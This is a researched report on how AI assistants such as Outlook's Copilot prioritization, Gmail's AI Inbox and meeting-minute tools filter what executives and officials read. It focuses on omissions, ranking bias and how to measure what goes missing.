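# AI assistants that summarize and prioritize what executives and officials read

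## How information reached leaders before AI, and what an assistant changes

In this report, an AI assistant is a product that ranks, summarizes or drafts what someone reads. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Since 2024, such assistants have begun to do this work for company executives and directors, ministers and senior officials. They sort incoming email, condense meetings and long papers, and write first drafts of briefings. The principal is the person whose reading the assistant filters. Principals have rarely read everything addressed to them, and long before computers they relied on other people to decide what they would see. Now software does part of the choosing, often under settings that the principal has never looked at.

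### Attention as the scarce resource

In a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints that passage and another in which Simon argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it, and the answer usually alarmed them but didn't lead them to cancel their subscriptions.

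A leader who receives two hundred messages a day and spends one minute on each needs three hours and twenty minutes to read them, before answering any.

In the part of the talk quoted in *Information and Attention*, Simon concluded from this that the crucial decision in designing an information system is how much it will let an organization withhold from the attention of everyone else in it. Designers usually begin with what the system will supply, which he called backwards. A system can save attention by receiving and storing material that other people would otherwise have to take in, or by turning that material into something that takes less time to read. An assistant does roughly the first when it triages, sorting incoming items by priority so that the principal sees some first and others late or never, and the second when it summarizes.

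He added that the system lightens the load on the rest of the organization only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An assistant easily meets this condition when it reduces forty pages to one, but not when it helps a junior official turn three bullet points into a six-page submission. Within one ministry, the second use could cancel the gains from the first.

On Simon's account, the purpose of a summary is to leave things out, so missing material is not a fault in itself. From here on, "omission" means an item or fact that mattered to the principal's decision but that the summary dropped or the ranking placed too low to be seen.

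### The people who did the rationing

Before AI assistants, fairly senior office staff summarized and prioritized what leaders read. In British government, a minister's private secretaries, who are civil servants, decide which papers go into the minister's box that evening and which can wait. A chief of staff does something similar for a president or chief executive, and usually controls the diary as well. The secretary to a company's board assembles the papers that directors receive before a meeting and helps set the agenda. All of them are gatekeepers, people who decide which information reaches someone else.

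Richard Nixon's White House is a well-documented case. H. R. Haldeman, the chief of staff from 1969 to 1973, controlled much of which people and papers reached the president. Nixon also got much of his news from a daily summary of newspapers, magazines and network television, written by a small staff under Patrick Buchanan, one of his speechwriters. Aides followed up on the comments and orders Nixon wrote in the margins, and the annotated copies survive in his presidential library. He was giving instructions based on summaries of reports he had mostly not seen. But he knew who had written the summaries, so he could allow for Buchanan's conservatism and low opinion of the television networks.

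Gatekeepers can skew the information they pass on without meaning to. In *Informing the Leader*, a study of how bureaucracies advise leaders in international crises, Schub argues that an adviser's post affects both what they emphasize and how much uncertainty they express. Analysts can often observe the number and location of an adversary's forces, but its domestic politics are harder to assess. On this argument, a leader who hears mainly from military advisers may get a more confident picture than one who hears mainly from diplomats, even if everyone reports honestly.

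Leaders can work around a gatekeeper. *Information and Attention* recommends that they leave most operational problems to the people closest to them, provided those people know when they must call for help, and that leaders regularly go and look at the work themselves. Delegating this way amounts to a filter whose rule everyone knows in advance. Looking at the work directly gives leaders an unfiltered sample of what is happening, which helps them find out how their other information is being filtered.

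### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

The Nixon summaries fit what organization theorists call uncertainty absorption, an idea from *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first edition 1958). Someone low in an organization draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes up the inference without the evidence. For example, a regional manager studies patchy sales figures, two angry letters from customers and a rumor about a competitor, and reports that demand will fall by about 5%. When the figure reaches the board, the board treats it as the forecast, even though nobody has resolved the uncertainty behind it.

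March and Simon saw two consequences. First, the recipient loses most of the ability to judge whether the message is right. The recipient can check that it is consistent and agrees with other reports, but beyond that has to trust the source and allow for its known biases. Second, the person who absorbs the uncertainty gains influence, because everyone further up reasons from that person's conclusion as if it were a fact. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) reports that the book had more than 29,000 citations by August 2019, and that later scholars had drawn on its ideas selectively.

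An assistant's summary absorbs uncertainty in the same sense, but its reader has different ways to compensate. Nixon could allow for Buchanan's leanings. A minister has no comparable sense of which way a language model leans, and the lean may change when the company that supplies the assistant or its underlying model releases a new version. But a leader can ask an assistant for the evidence at any hour and get it in seconds, which was never true of a regional manager, though leaders may not ask.

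### Matters that never come up

Uncertainty absorption concerns what leaders believe about questions they are already considering. Gatekeepers also affect which questions reach them. The classic text on this is a political science paper, Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which responded to a disagreement among scholars about who ran American cities. In the 1950s and early 1960s, sociologists kept finding that power was concentrated, while political scientists, who mostly studied how particular disputes came out, found it widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz argued that both camps had overlooked a second face of power. People exercise power by winning disputes, but also by keeping disputes from starting, which they do by sustaining values and procedures that confine public debate to issues that threaten nobody important.

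Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the moment comes. There is no vote or quarrel for the minutes to record, so a researcher who counted only decisions would conclude that no one had exercised any power. Bachrach and Baratz later called this nondecision-making. A plainer term is agenda-setting power, which means influence over which matters come up for decision, as distinct from influence over the decision itself.

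Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, found the idea of nondecisions suggestive but not much use as an analytic tool, partly because it combined issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda with issues that stay off it because of a general bias in how the institution works. The same objection applies to assistants. Suppose an executive never sees a complaint about a supplier. An administrator may have written a rule that sends all supplier mail to a low-priority folder, or the software may have given the complaint a low score because the executive had ignored similar messages for years. The executive is equally uninformed in both cases, but only in the first is there a person to hold responsible. Telling the two apart requires knowing who can change what the assistant surfaces, and at which level.

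Assistants are easier to study than city politics in one respect. The speech the professor never gave left no record, but an auditor can still find a buried email in the mailbox.

### How a language model ranks a message and summarizes a text

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then adjust each token's list to reflect the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". The model uses the adjusted numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It uses this same operation to rank and to summarize.

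To rank a message, a product can give a model the text, instructions about what counts as important, and perhaps some facts about the principal, such as job title, calendar and frequent correspondents, then ask it for a label. The model might give "high" a probability of 0.2, "normal" 0.7 and "low" 0.1. The product sorts the messages by label or score and holds those below a cutoff for later. Another design turns each message into a list of numbers and trains a smaller program to predict, from the principal's past behavior, whether the principal will answer it. Products can combine the two designs.

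An assistant estimates a message's importance from its wording and history. An engineer who has never written to the chief executive might send a mildly worded note with no deadline, headed "Quick question about the valve test". A capable model working from the full text may well see that the third paragraph describes a safety problem. A system that relies on past behavior will probably rank the note low, because the chief executive has never answered anyone at that level. The bias that Bachrach and Baratz described can then get into the software without anyone putting it there, because the leader's past attention shapes what the system shows.

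To produce a summary, the product gives the model the source text and an instruction such as "give the main points in five lines". The model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the summary is finished. In this basic procedure the model never lists all the facts and strikes some out, so nobody can inspect a list of what it omitted. Some models write out intermediate reasoning first, which may mention material that the summary then drops, but the executive or official seldom sees it. Training also affects what a summary omits. Developers commonly adjust a model according to ratings of its answers, and a rater can tell at a glance whether a summary is clear and short but has to read the original carefully to tell whether it is complete.

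Information can also be lost when the material is long. A product may cut a large file into pieces, summarize each piece and then summarize the summaries. Or it may search the file for passages that look relevant and pass only those to the model. If the first stage leaves out a fact, later stages cannot recover it, however good the model is.

### False statements, distorted emphasis and omissions

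Suppose a finance director sends the chief executive a twelve-page memo recommending that the company close a plant, which would save £4 million a year. The saving depends on a permit that the regulator has not yet granted, and the company's auditor disputes the method used to calculate it. An assistant reduces the memo to five lines, which could mislead the chief executive in three ways.

They could falsely put the saving at £14 million, but the reader could check that figure with a quick search of the memo.

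They could spend four lines on the saving and close by noting that "some questions about method remain". Every word would be accurate, but the emphasis would be badly wrong. Even so, the closing note would let a suspicious reader ask what the questions are and who is raising them.

Or the five lines could leave out the permit. Nothing in them would prompt a question, and the chief executive could check each line against the memo, find all five correct, and still not learn that the saving may never happen.

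Distorted emphasis and omission overlap, since distorted emphasis usually comes from leaving out some detail. Readers can sometimes notice an omission. An executive who has closed plants before will expect a line about permits and notice that it is missing. But this depends on what the reader already knows, and it works worst for facts nobody would have expected, which are often the most useful.

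The cost of checking differs as well. Verifying a statement takes one look at the source. Finding an omission, for a reader with no idea what is missing, can take a reading of the entire source, which is the expense that the summary was meant to spare. Simon's arithmetic works against the reader here: the more attention an assistant saves, the more it costs to find out what it left out. (There are cheaper methods than reading everything, and researchers have measured how much summaries omit, but both need someone to go looking.)

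### Counting what went missing

The simplest measure is the miss rate, the share of important items that the assistant fails to surface. If 20 important messages arrive in a day and the assistant surfaces 17, the miss rate is 3/20, or 15%.

If those 20 important messages arrived among 200 in all, a vendor could truthfully advertise that its product buried something important only 3 times in 200, or 1.5%. But the principal needs to know what share of the important messages was buried, which is 3 in 20, or 15%.

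A miss rate also means little without the amount of reading that went with it, because an assistant can reach 0% by surfacing everything. If the assistant showed the principal 40 of the 200 messages, including 17 of the 20 important ones, its miss rate was 15%. Forty messages picked at random would have contained about 4 of the important ones, for a miss rate of 80%. The assistant therefore did much better than chance, and the principal read only a fifth of the mail. Whether that is good enough depends on which 3 messages it missed, because the measure counts a lunch invitation from a major investor the same as a resignation letter from the head of safety.

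The number of important messages, 20, is the hardest figure to establish because someone has to decide which messages were important without relying on the assistant's ranking. The principal could read everything for a week and mark the messages that mattered. Otherwise, people tend to learn that a buried message was important only after the event it warned about.

### Direct and upstream use

In direct use, the principal personally reads through an assistant, as when a chief executive opens a mailbox that it has already sorted. In upstream use, staff use an assistant to prepare what the principal reads. For example, a private secretary might run a long consultation response through an assistant, edit the result and put a one-page note in the minister's box. The minister may not know that software was used to prepare the note.

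Most of the public evidence concerns upstream use, where staff use the tool before passing material on, and this is in some ways harder to judge than direct use. In direct use, the principal at least knows that a machine did the sorting, and can usually open the original with a click. In upstream use, the assistant filters the material and then a staff member filters it again, and the result depends on whether the staff member has read the source. A secretary who knows the consultation response can catch an omission before it goes any further, but one who has read only the summary can't, and will add some omissions of their own. If the assistant misses 15% of the important points and the secretary, working only from the summary, drops a tenth of the rest, the minister misses 23.5% (1 − 0.85 × 0.9). The note still goes up under the secretary's name, and the minister will allow for the secretary's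 known habits but not for the software's.

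## Email triage in Outlook and Gmail

Email triage is often direct use. A well-documented example is Prioritize my inbox, an Outlook feature that runs on Copilot, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. *RM411302* (2024), an entry in Microsoft's public list of planned features, described it in September 2024, and the first customers got it in April 2025. Microsoft began removing it on October 26, 2026 and expects to finish by the end of March 2027, so some users still have it.

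### How Outlook scores a message

The feature requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot license, a paid add-on to a business subscription, and the user has to switch it on. During setup, the user gives at least one plain-language instruction about what counts as high priority. Microsoft's examples include "It's from my manager" and "It's about a customer complaint".

Copilot scores each new message as high, normal or low priority when it arrives. Microsoft's help page *Prioritize my inbox* lists the factors as the people on the thread, their job titles, the content of the message "and more". Copilot is also more likely to give a high score when the recipient has to act on the message. Scoring runs alongside delivery, so it doesn't delay the mail. Copilot never rescores old messages, so if an executive adds an instruction on Tuesday, Monday's mail keeps its original score.

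Copilot also starts with a set of rules that Microsoft has not published. Tony Redmond, who has written about Microsoft's products since the 1990s, guessed at these rules about three months after the rollout began, in Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art*. He thought they probably favor messages from people above the user in the management chain, messages from regular correspondents, personal messages over automatic ones, and messages with attachments or shared files. Copilot can also use the Graph, Microsoft's store of data about who works with whom and on what, to work out the user's position in the organization. Redmond called the processing a "black box" that users control only through their instructions.

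Microsoft's descriptions are not quite consistent about whether Copilot considers the user's past behavior when it prioritizes email. The help page does not list it as a factor. But in an article about its own staff's use of the feature, Microsoft put past behavior first, and Matthew Marzynski, a product manager, described a "watch me and learn how I work" model. If the article is right, Copilot can pick up a bias from the messages an executive has ignored.

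A message with a high score gets an upward arrow beside it. Low-priority messages get a downward arrow only if the user turns that option on, so by default they look the same in the list as messages scored normal. The user can also sort the inbox by score or filter it to show only high-priority mail. An executive can use these features together with Focused Inbox, an older Outlook feature that splits mail into two tabs, Focused and Other, according to how the user has dealt with earlier messages.

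Copilot can also replace the first line of each email, which Outlook's message list normally shows, with a generated headline. People who write to busy executives often learn to put the important point in the opening sentence, but before opening the email, the executive may see only Copilot's wording of that point or of something else in the message.

When the user opens a high-priority message, a few lines at the top explain why Copilot marked it. Outlook stores this text with the message in a field called CopilotInboxScoreReason, which Redmond found. An auditor could collect a month of these reasons and look for patterns. However, a language model writes them, and a plausible reason may not be what produced the score. Because the text explains why a message matters, it helps an executive spot a trivial message that Copilot marked as important, but not an important one that Copilot scored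 low and the executive never opened.

### Mail that Copilot never scores

Some messages get no score at all. Microsoft's help page lists these:

- mail that goes to a folder other than the inbox, for example because the user has a rule that files it in a subfolder
- mail that the sender marked as low importance
- encrypted messages whose content Copilot can't access
- messages with very little content
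- meeting mail, such as invitations, refusals and proposals for a new time
- out-of-office replies and notices that a message could not be delivered
- messages in quarantine
- mail that users send to themselves

Most of the exclusions on the list are sensible. But the high-priority filter shows only mail that Copilot has scored high, so an executive who reads through that filter will not see any mail on the list, however urgent. Encrypted mail is the obvious problem, because people tend to encrypt legal advice, personnel matters and news of a possible takeover. A message from the head of safety that says only "Call me now" may be excluded for having very little content. A subordinate who has to report bad news but doesn't want it noticed can mark the message as low importance, so that Copilot doesn't score it, and still say truthfully that the executive was told.

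Subfolders may be the most common pitfall, because executives and their secretaries have often built up filing rules over many years. If a rule moves all mail from the regulator into a subfolder, Copilot never evaluates that mail. The executive may assume that Copilot covers the whole mailbox, when it covers only the mail that the rules haven't moved.

### The same warning from two senders

Suppose a manufacturer's chief executive has the feature switched on and receives this message: "The relief valve failed at 80% of rated pressure in yesterday's test. Please hold Friday's shipment until we know why." The sender is a junior engineer in one case and a vice president in the other.

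The vice president's email and the engineer's have the same content and make the same request for action, which counts toward a high score for both. They differ in two of the factors Microsoft names, the people on the thread and their job titles. If past behavior counts, they differ in that too, since the chief executive has presumably replied to the vice president many times and never to the engineer.

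Of the starting rules Redmond guesses at, only the one about regular correspondents would favor the vice president over the other sender. Neither message has an attachment, and both come from people. The management-chain rule, as he describes it, favors people above the recipient, and both senders are below. (The closest thing a chief executive has to a manager is the chair of the board, who may well write from an outside address.)

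It is unclear how Copilot would score the two messages, because Microsoft has not published how much a job title counts or in which direction. The words "failed" and "hold Friday's shipment" might outweigh everything else, so that both messages get an arrow. Or the engineer's message might be rated "normal" and sit unmarked among sixty others.

The chief executive could narrow the gap by adding an instruction such as "It mentions a failed safety test", which doesn't refer to rank. Microsoft's help page recommends phrases like this over single words. But the instruction covers only the kinds of warning the chief executive thought of in advance.

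A company with licenses could measure how much the sender affects a message's priority. It could write, say, 100 messages, send each one to a test mailbox twice, once from a vice president's account and once from an engineer's, and count how many from each account get a high-priority arrow. If 90 of the vice president's messages and 60 of the engineer's did, rank and familiarity would account for a difference of 30 percentage points on that set of messages. The test mailbox would need a realistic history, or the result would be a poor guide to how the feature treats a chief executive's real mailbox. The test can be run on this feature only until March 2027 at the latest.

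### How many people had it, and who could refuse it

Microsoft said the rollout reached 3.7 million email accounts in more than 2,000 tenants (a tenant is one organization's account with Microsoft). It also made the feature available to all 220,000 of its own employees. The rollout averaged at most about 1,850 accounts per tenant, so many of the organizations were probably large enough to have executives with a serious email problem. But each user still had to opt in, and Microsoft's article gives no figure for how many did or how many of those were senior.

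Demand was a concern at the start. Microsoft's March 2025 notice to customers, *MC1020481* (2025), offered the feature first come, first served. Practical 365 quoted a further condition that once a certain number of users had turned it on, others would temporarily be unable to do so. Redmond guessed that Microsoft was protecting its mail servers from the extra load.

At that stage administrators could not remove the option from their users' menus. An organization that did not want software to rank its directors' mail could either withhold Copilot licenses from them, which also took away everything else in Copilot, or ask them not to turn the feature on.

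### The withdrawal

In late June 2025, Microsoft began adding a priority view to Outlook's mobile apps that let users swipe between high-priority messages and messages that needed a reply. The view covered one to three days of mail. Microsoft had removed it by February 4, 2026 "in response to user feedback and costs", according to the updated notice in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Outlook for iOS/Android*. The removal is a loss for triage, since many executives read mail on a phone between meetings.

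The retirement of the whole feature followed in October. Microsoft said the change lets it "simplify the Outlook Copilot experience and focus our ongoing investments", as quoted in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Prioritize My Inbox Fades Away by March 2027* (2026). Windows Central's *Once called an email revolution by Microsoft* notes that one Microsoft manager had said the year before that the feature "revolutionizes email".

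Office Watch's *Outlook's Prioritize My Inbox Is Going Away* (2026) suggests that too few people used the feature, or that it didn't work well enough to justify the upkeep, but this is a guess. Cost is a reasonable guess too, given the cap on users in 2025 and the reason Microsoft gave for dropping the mobile view, but Microsoft has not said it dropped the rest because of cost. The retirement is therefore weak evidence about how well the ranking worked.

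Microsoft controls whether the feature stays available, and neither users nor administrators can opt out of its removal. Users will lose the arrows, headlines, explanations and filter, along with the instructions they wrote. Microsoft has mentioned no way to export the instructions, and Office Watch advises copying them out by hand. An executive who set the feature up carefully may have no other written statement of what they think is important.

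Microsoft first gave mid-November 2026 as the end date, then moved it to March 2027. Users can't tell on which day in that period their own arrows will stop, and until they notice, they could take the missing arrows to mean they have no urgent mail.

### Gmail's AI Inbox

Google introduced its competitor, AI Inbox, in January 2026. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and gives the user a separate view of top priorities and topics to catch up on. Outlook's feature marks messages within the full list, while AI Inbox leaves out any message the software doesn't select, so the user has to go to the ordinary inbox to find it.

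The two products also differ in how they identify important people. Outlook can look up a job title in the company directory. At the launch, Google said that AI Inbox would identify important contacts from the people a user emails often, the contacts list, and relationships inferred from message content. This makes sense because a personal Gmail account has no organization chart. The junior engineer would start at a disadvantage in either product, in Outlook perhaps because of rank and in Gmail because the engineer and the boss have not emailed each other. A sentence in the message such as "I run the valve tests at the Leeds plant" might help in Gmail, if the model uses it. Google has not published the weights either.

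AI Inbox has probably reached few leaders at work. The May 2026 version of Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* listed it only in English and only for subscribers in the United States to AI Ultra, one of Google's paid AI plans. The page listed most of the other features, but not AI Inbox, as available in Google Workspace, the version of Gmail and related programs that organizations buy.

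Blake Barnes, Gmail's head of product, called AI Inbox the "furthest out there" of the new features in an interview reported in *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said Google tests its AI features on large sets of sample inputs to make sure their output stays grounded in the facts. Answers to questions about the inbox also cite the emails they came from. These checks can catch false statements, but not an important message that AI Inbox leaves out.

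Google promised in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that Gemini processes inbox content only for the task in hand and does not keep it afterward. Most users will be glad of that, but someone who later wants to know why a message was left off the list may not find a stored reason like the one Outlook keeps with a message.

### What accuracy figures would have to show

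*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010), by Douglas Aberdeen and two colleagues at Google, describes an earlier system for ranking email. The system estimated the probability that a user would act on a message, such as by opening or answering it, within a set time after delivery. Its accuracy was about 80% when measured against users' own judgments.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many important messages an email triage system misses. If a system with 80% accuracy sorts 200 messages, 20 of them important, it gets 40 wrong. Those errors could all be trivial messages marked as important, for a miss rate of zero, or they could be all 20 important messages plus 20 false alarms, for a miss rate of 100%. A program that marked every message as unimportant would be 90% accurate and miss all 20 important ones.

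Even this much is hard to find for the newer products. Microsoft's help page, its article about its own staff, and the interview with Barnes contain no accuracy figures. Redmond's review describes how the feature behaves in his own mailbox but doesn't count errors. Microsoft does offer testimony from three of its product managers, one of whom, Mark Stratford, said that the feature saved time and showed which mail was important. None of the three mentions checking the mail that Copilot did not mark.

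In June 2026 Microsoft began placing Copilot's suggestions in Outlook's search box, above the user's own messages. It cancelled the change after three months of complaints that the AI answers were burying the emails people wanted, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Cancels Copilot Search in Outlook, But the Copilot Button Gets Bigger*. People searching for an email know it exists and notice at once when it doesn't appear. They usually have no particular message in mind when they read an inbox that has been ranked for them, so the absence of complaints about triage is poor evidence that it works.

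### From marking mail to moving it

Microsoft was already offering a different kind of triage by the time it retired Prioritize my inbox. On April 27, 2026, it announced what it calls agentic features for Outlook, which let Copilot carry out tasks in the mailbox as well as answer questions about it. Sareen (2026) began the announcement, *Copilot in Outlook*, by saying that Outlook used to be where people worked and was now "where Copilot works for you". Sareen also promised, in a line quoted by Thurrott, that Copilot "surfaces what matters most before you even ask".

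The features went first to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, where the new mode was on by default. According to the notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, administrators did not need to do anything, users could switch back to plain chat, and users in the European Union did not get the new default. Copilot could also resolve calendar conflicts, at first only in Outlook for Windows and on the web (Mitchell, *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox*, 2026). In October, Microsoft rebuilt the rest of Copilot in Outlook around chat as well (Microsoft, *MC1458470*, 2026).

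A user can now tell Copilot to pin, flag, archive, delete or move messages, mark them as junk, or create a rule for future mail. Copilot asks for confirmation only if a command affects more than five emails. Microsoft gives "Archive all unread emails from Sarah today" as an example of a command. If Sarah has sent four unread messages today, Copilot archives them all without asking, even if one withdraws the figures in the other three. The number of messages is a reasonable guide to how much work it would take to undo a mistake, but it is unrelated to how much any one message matters.

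Rules deserve separate attention because they persist. Suppose an executive says in passing, "Keep the supplier newsletters out of my way", and Copilot writes a rule that moves all mail from the suppliers' addresses to a folder. Six months later, a supplier uses the same address to report a contaminated batch, and the executive may not remember the request. But a rule is easier to inspect than a score, because it sits in a list that anyone with access to the mailbox can read, and it does the same thing every time. Debnam objected that theorists of power lumped deliberate suppression together with general bias. That objection is easier to answer when the cause of a missing message is a written rule with a known author.

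Much of the rest depends on what the user asks. Office Watch suggests replacing the arrows with a question such as "Which emails from today need a reply from me?" but notes that the user has to remember to ask it. The wording is also a problem, because a correct answer would leave out an engineer's note that describes a failed test but doesn't ask for anything.

### When a secretary asks the questions

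Many executives have a secretary who reads their mail first and decides what to pass on, using delegate access, which is permission to work in someone else's mailbox. Microsoft's *MC1246031* (2026), a notice from March, announced that Copilot's chat, summaries and drafting would work in shared and delegate mailboxes, and listed executive assistants first among the intended users. The general release began in May, and Microsoft expected to complete it by early June.

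A secretary's use of Copilot on an executive's mail is upstream use, and the executive may see no sign of it. Copilot saves the conversation in the secretary's account, even though the mail belongs to the executive. Microsoft did this so that people who share a mailbox would not see one another's questions, which makes sense for a support desk with twelve staff. In a chief executive's office, it means the executive cannot look up what the secretary asked or what Copilot answered. If the secretary asks for "anything urgent from the plants this week" and gets three items, the executive hears about those three.

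In an office that uses a shared mailbox, such as a minister's correspondence unit, software could sort the mail before even the secretary sees it. *Ignite 2026 Digest* (de Rooij, 2026), a review of the announcements from Microsoft's annual Ignite conference in November 2026, describes a demonstration of a classifier that sorts incoming mail into categories staff have described in ordinary language. The classifier attaches a confidence score to each decision, so the organization can send uncertain cases to a person.

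A confidence score is an improvement on an unexplained label. An office might have a person review any letter that scores below 0.8. That person would see a letter the classifier labels routine with a confidence of 0.55, but not one it labels routine with a confidence of 0.95, even if the label is wrong. The safeguard therefore depends on the classifier assigning low confidence to its mistakes. Microsoft's presenters did not say when customers would get the feature.

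### The Home and Today briefings

Microsoft's newest products rank more than email. On November 17, 2026, the company made Home generally available. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, by Microsoft executive Spataro (2026), presents Home as the starting point in the Copilot app, where users review recent activity, get suggestions and pick up unfinished work. Home includes Today, a feature in preview that Spataro calls a "command center" across mail, calendar and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. *Microsoft Today* (Touil, 2026) describes it as a briefing that draws on email, calendar and chats to show the user's priorities.

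These products rely on a system called Work IQ, which selects material from an organization's data for Copilot to use. According to Spataro, it "identifies what you can ignore". That aim is consistent with Simon's view that an information system should be designed around what it withholds, though Simon assumed the designers would know what to withhold. Spataro claims that the answers are accurate and efficient but gives no figures for how often Work IQ discards something the user needed.

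A briefing like Today could connect a customer's unanswered email with tomorrow's meeting with that customer and put both at the top, which a ranked inbox can't do. But a finished list of priorities also gives the executive a stronger reason to stop reading there. The executive has to leave the briefing to find out what else came in, whereas the other 160 messages in a ranked inbox are just further down the same page.

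Microsoft is also moving from listing messages to suggesting tasks. Cowork, the part of Copilot that handles longer tasks, now scans a user's email, meetings and chats and suggests what to hand over to it next. Microsoft (2026) gives the examples of preparing for a customer call and answering a thread that is waiting for the user. Cowork starts when the user picks a suggestion. This comes close to agenda-setting power in the ordinary sense, because the suggestions affect what executives work on next as well as what they read. Microsoft released the suggestions to Frontier customers in November, and in the same month extended Cowork itself to its separate cloud service for American government customers.

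Autopilot, which also began to reach Frontier customers at the conference, is a permanent assistant with its own mailbox and calendar. Users can delegate work to it by email. De Rooij notes that Microsoft is testing a version in which colleagues can also deal with a user's Autopilot. If that becomes normal, a warning might go to the Autopilot's mailbox and never reach the executive's own. An auditor looking for buried mail would then have to search both.

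Few leaders can be using most of these features yet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the conference announcements and found only 76 generally available, most of them for software developers and customers of Microsoft's cloud. Home was among the 76, but Autopilot required access to Frontier.

### What executives say about their own use

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Bloomberg Businessweek in May 2025 that he relied on Copilot to summarize his Outlook and Teams messages and that it was very good at triaging his mail. Tim Cook, as Apple's chief executive, told WSJ Magazine in October 2024 that he used Apple's AI to summarize long emails and that the minutes saved added up.

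Both men were describing products their companies sell, and neither mentions a message the software missed, so their accounts are weak evidence of its accuracy. They do reasonably suggest that some top executives at large companies personally use an assistant to read their email.

In August 2025 Nadella published five of the requests he makes to Copilot. One asks what is likely to be on a particular person's mind before their next meeting. Another has Copilot work out from a month of his calendar and email which projects take up his time. A third asks whether a product launch is on track, tells Copilot to check engineering progress, pilot program results and risks, and asks for a probability. Such a number invites the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. Nadella can ask Copilot what the number is based on, but managers who hear him quote a figure such as 70% at the next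 meeting will probably have only the number.

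## Meeting summaries and minutes

An executive who suspects that Outlook has buried a message can search the mailbox for it, but can't search for a remark made in a meeting unless someone recorded the meeting. Even then, the executive usually reads a summary of a transcript of the recording, and each stage can lose information.

A chief executive who has an assistant summarize a meeting they attended (direct use) can check the summary against memory, but a minister who missed the meeting and reads a note that staff drafted with an assistant (upstream use) can't check it that way.

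### From speech to a page of decisions

Speech recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript. Crosstalk, a poor microphone or an unfamiliar accent can garble a sentence or remove it, so the transcript is least accurate for the people who are hardest to hear. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how Cisco tests the summaries in Webex, its meeting software. In a month's data on 2,178 meetings, an automatic rule flagged 254, or about 12%, for a poor transcript and a high level of noise.

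The software also has to work out who said what, so it cuts the audio into segments and assigns each one a speaker. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common error in which the software combines one person's short remark, which may contain the key point, with someone else's longer one in a single segment.

A language model then selects what matters and writes it up in one step, usually following a template of headings and instructions such as "list the decisions, then the actions with an owner for each". The result is quick to read and easy to act on, but it has no obvious place for an objection that didn't change the outcome. When several people discuss one topic, the summary can also become too general and omit the differences between their positions.

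The model can fix some transcription mistakes, for example by inferring from context that "physical year" should be "fiscal year". *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two speech recognition competitions, notes that a summary can be useful even when the transcript and speaker labels are imperfect. But context helps least with unexpected names or figures, and it can't restore a sentence missing from the transcript. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a study that included medical conversations, many models' summaries scored notably lower when based on automatic transcripts than on human ones.

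### A short exchange and its summary

Suppose the managers of a hospital group meet to decide when to switch to a new appointment-booking system. The chief executive is away. Okafor, who runs operations, proposes March 1. Reid, the finance director, agrees, "as long as the supplier has signed the penalty clause by then". Lin, a data manager sitting far from the microphone, says the team tried the system in two clinics, and in one of them it lost about one booking in fifty. Okafor talks over the end of Lin's sentence to promise staff training in February. Marsh, the head of nursing, would rather wait until May, because March is the worst month for staff sickness. The chair notes the point and settles on March.

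The software picks up Lin's words about the two clinics but not the lost bookings, and joins what it has to Okafor's remark. The assistant then writes:

> **Decision:** Move to the new booking system on March 1. Operations confirmed that the system has been tried in two clinics. Finance agreed to the date.
>
> **Action:** Okafor will arrange staff training in February.

The summary turns Lin's warning into a reassurance that seems to come from the person who proposed the date. It also omits Reid's condition and leaves out Marsh's objection, which led to no action.

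The transcript includes the condition and the objection, but only the audio or Lin could supply the figure for lost bookings. If the draft goes to Reid, Reid will probably restore the condition, because people tend to notice when their own words are missing. Lin, however, may not be on the distribution list. A human note-taker could have made most of the same mistakes, but someone in the room could also have asked Lin to repeat the figure.

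### Minute, the British government's tool

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built Minute, a tool for taking meeting minutes. It is part of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. At the launch in January 2025, Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* (2025) reported that Minute would recognize speakers, write minutes in the official Cabinet Office style, and handle meetings classified up to Official-Sensitive, a marking below Secret.

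A user uploads a recording or makes one in the app. The software sends the audio to a transcription service, such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, chosen according to the recording's length and quality, according to *Minute*, the documentation for the program's code. A language model then turns the transcript into minutes. A 30-minute meeting takes about five to ten minutes to transcribe, according to NDX, a government site where public bodies can try the tool.

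Minute's documentation lists templates for Cabinet meetings, planning committees, care assessments and general use. Adding another requires a programmer to write it in code and put it in a folder that the program reads when it starts. So the people who run a copy of Minute decide which templates are available, and staff choose among them. Councils that tried Minute in 2025 asked for their own templates, but the Incubator concentrated on common types of meeting, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. Some staff improvised by using the planning template for other long or complex meetings. That template presumably steers the model toward what matters in a planning decision, which may not be what matters in a meeting about a contract.

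British Cabinet minutes traditionally list many of the points made in discussion without naming the people who made them. This protects collective responsibility, the rule that ministers defend decisions together whatever they argued in private. A Cabinet-style template that followed this convention would omit some names on purpose, so an absent minister could not tell whether an objection came from the Treasury or from someone with little stake in the matter.

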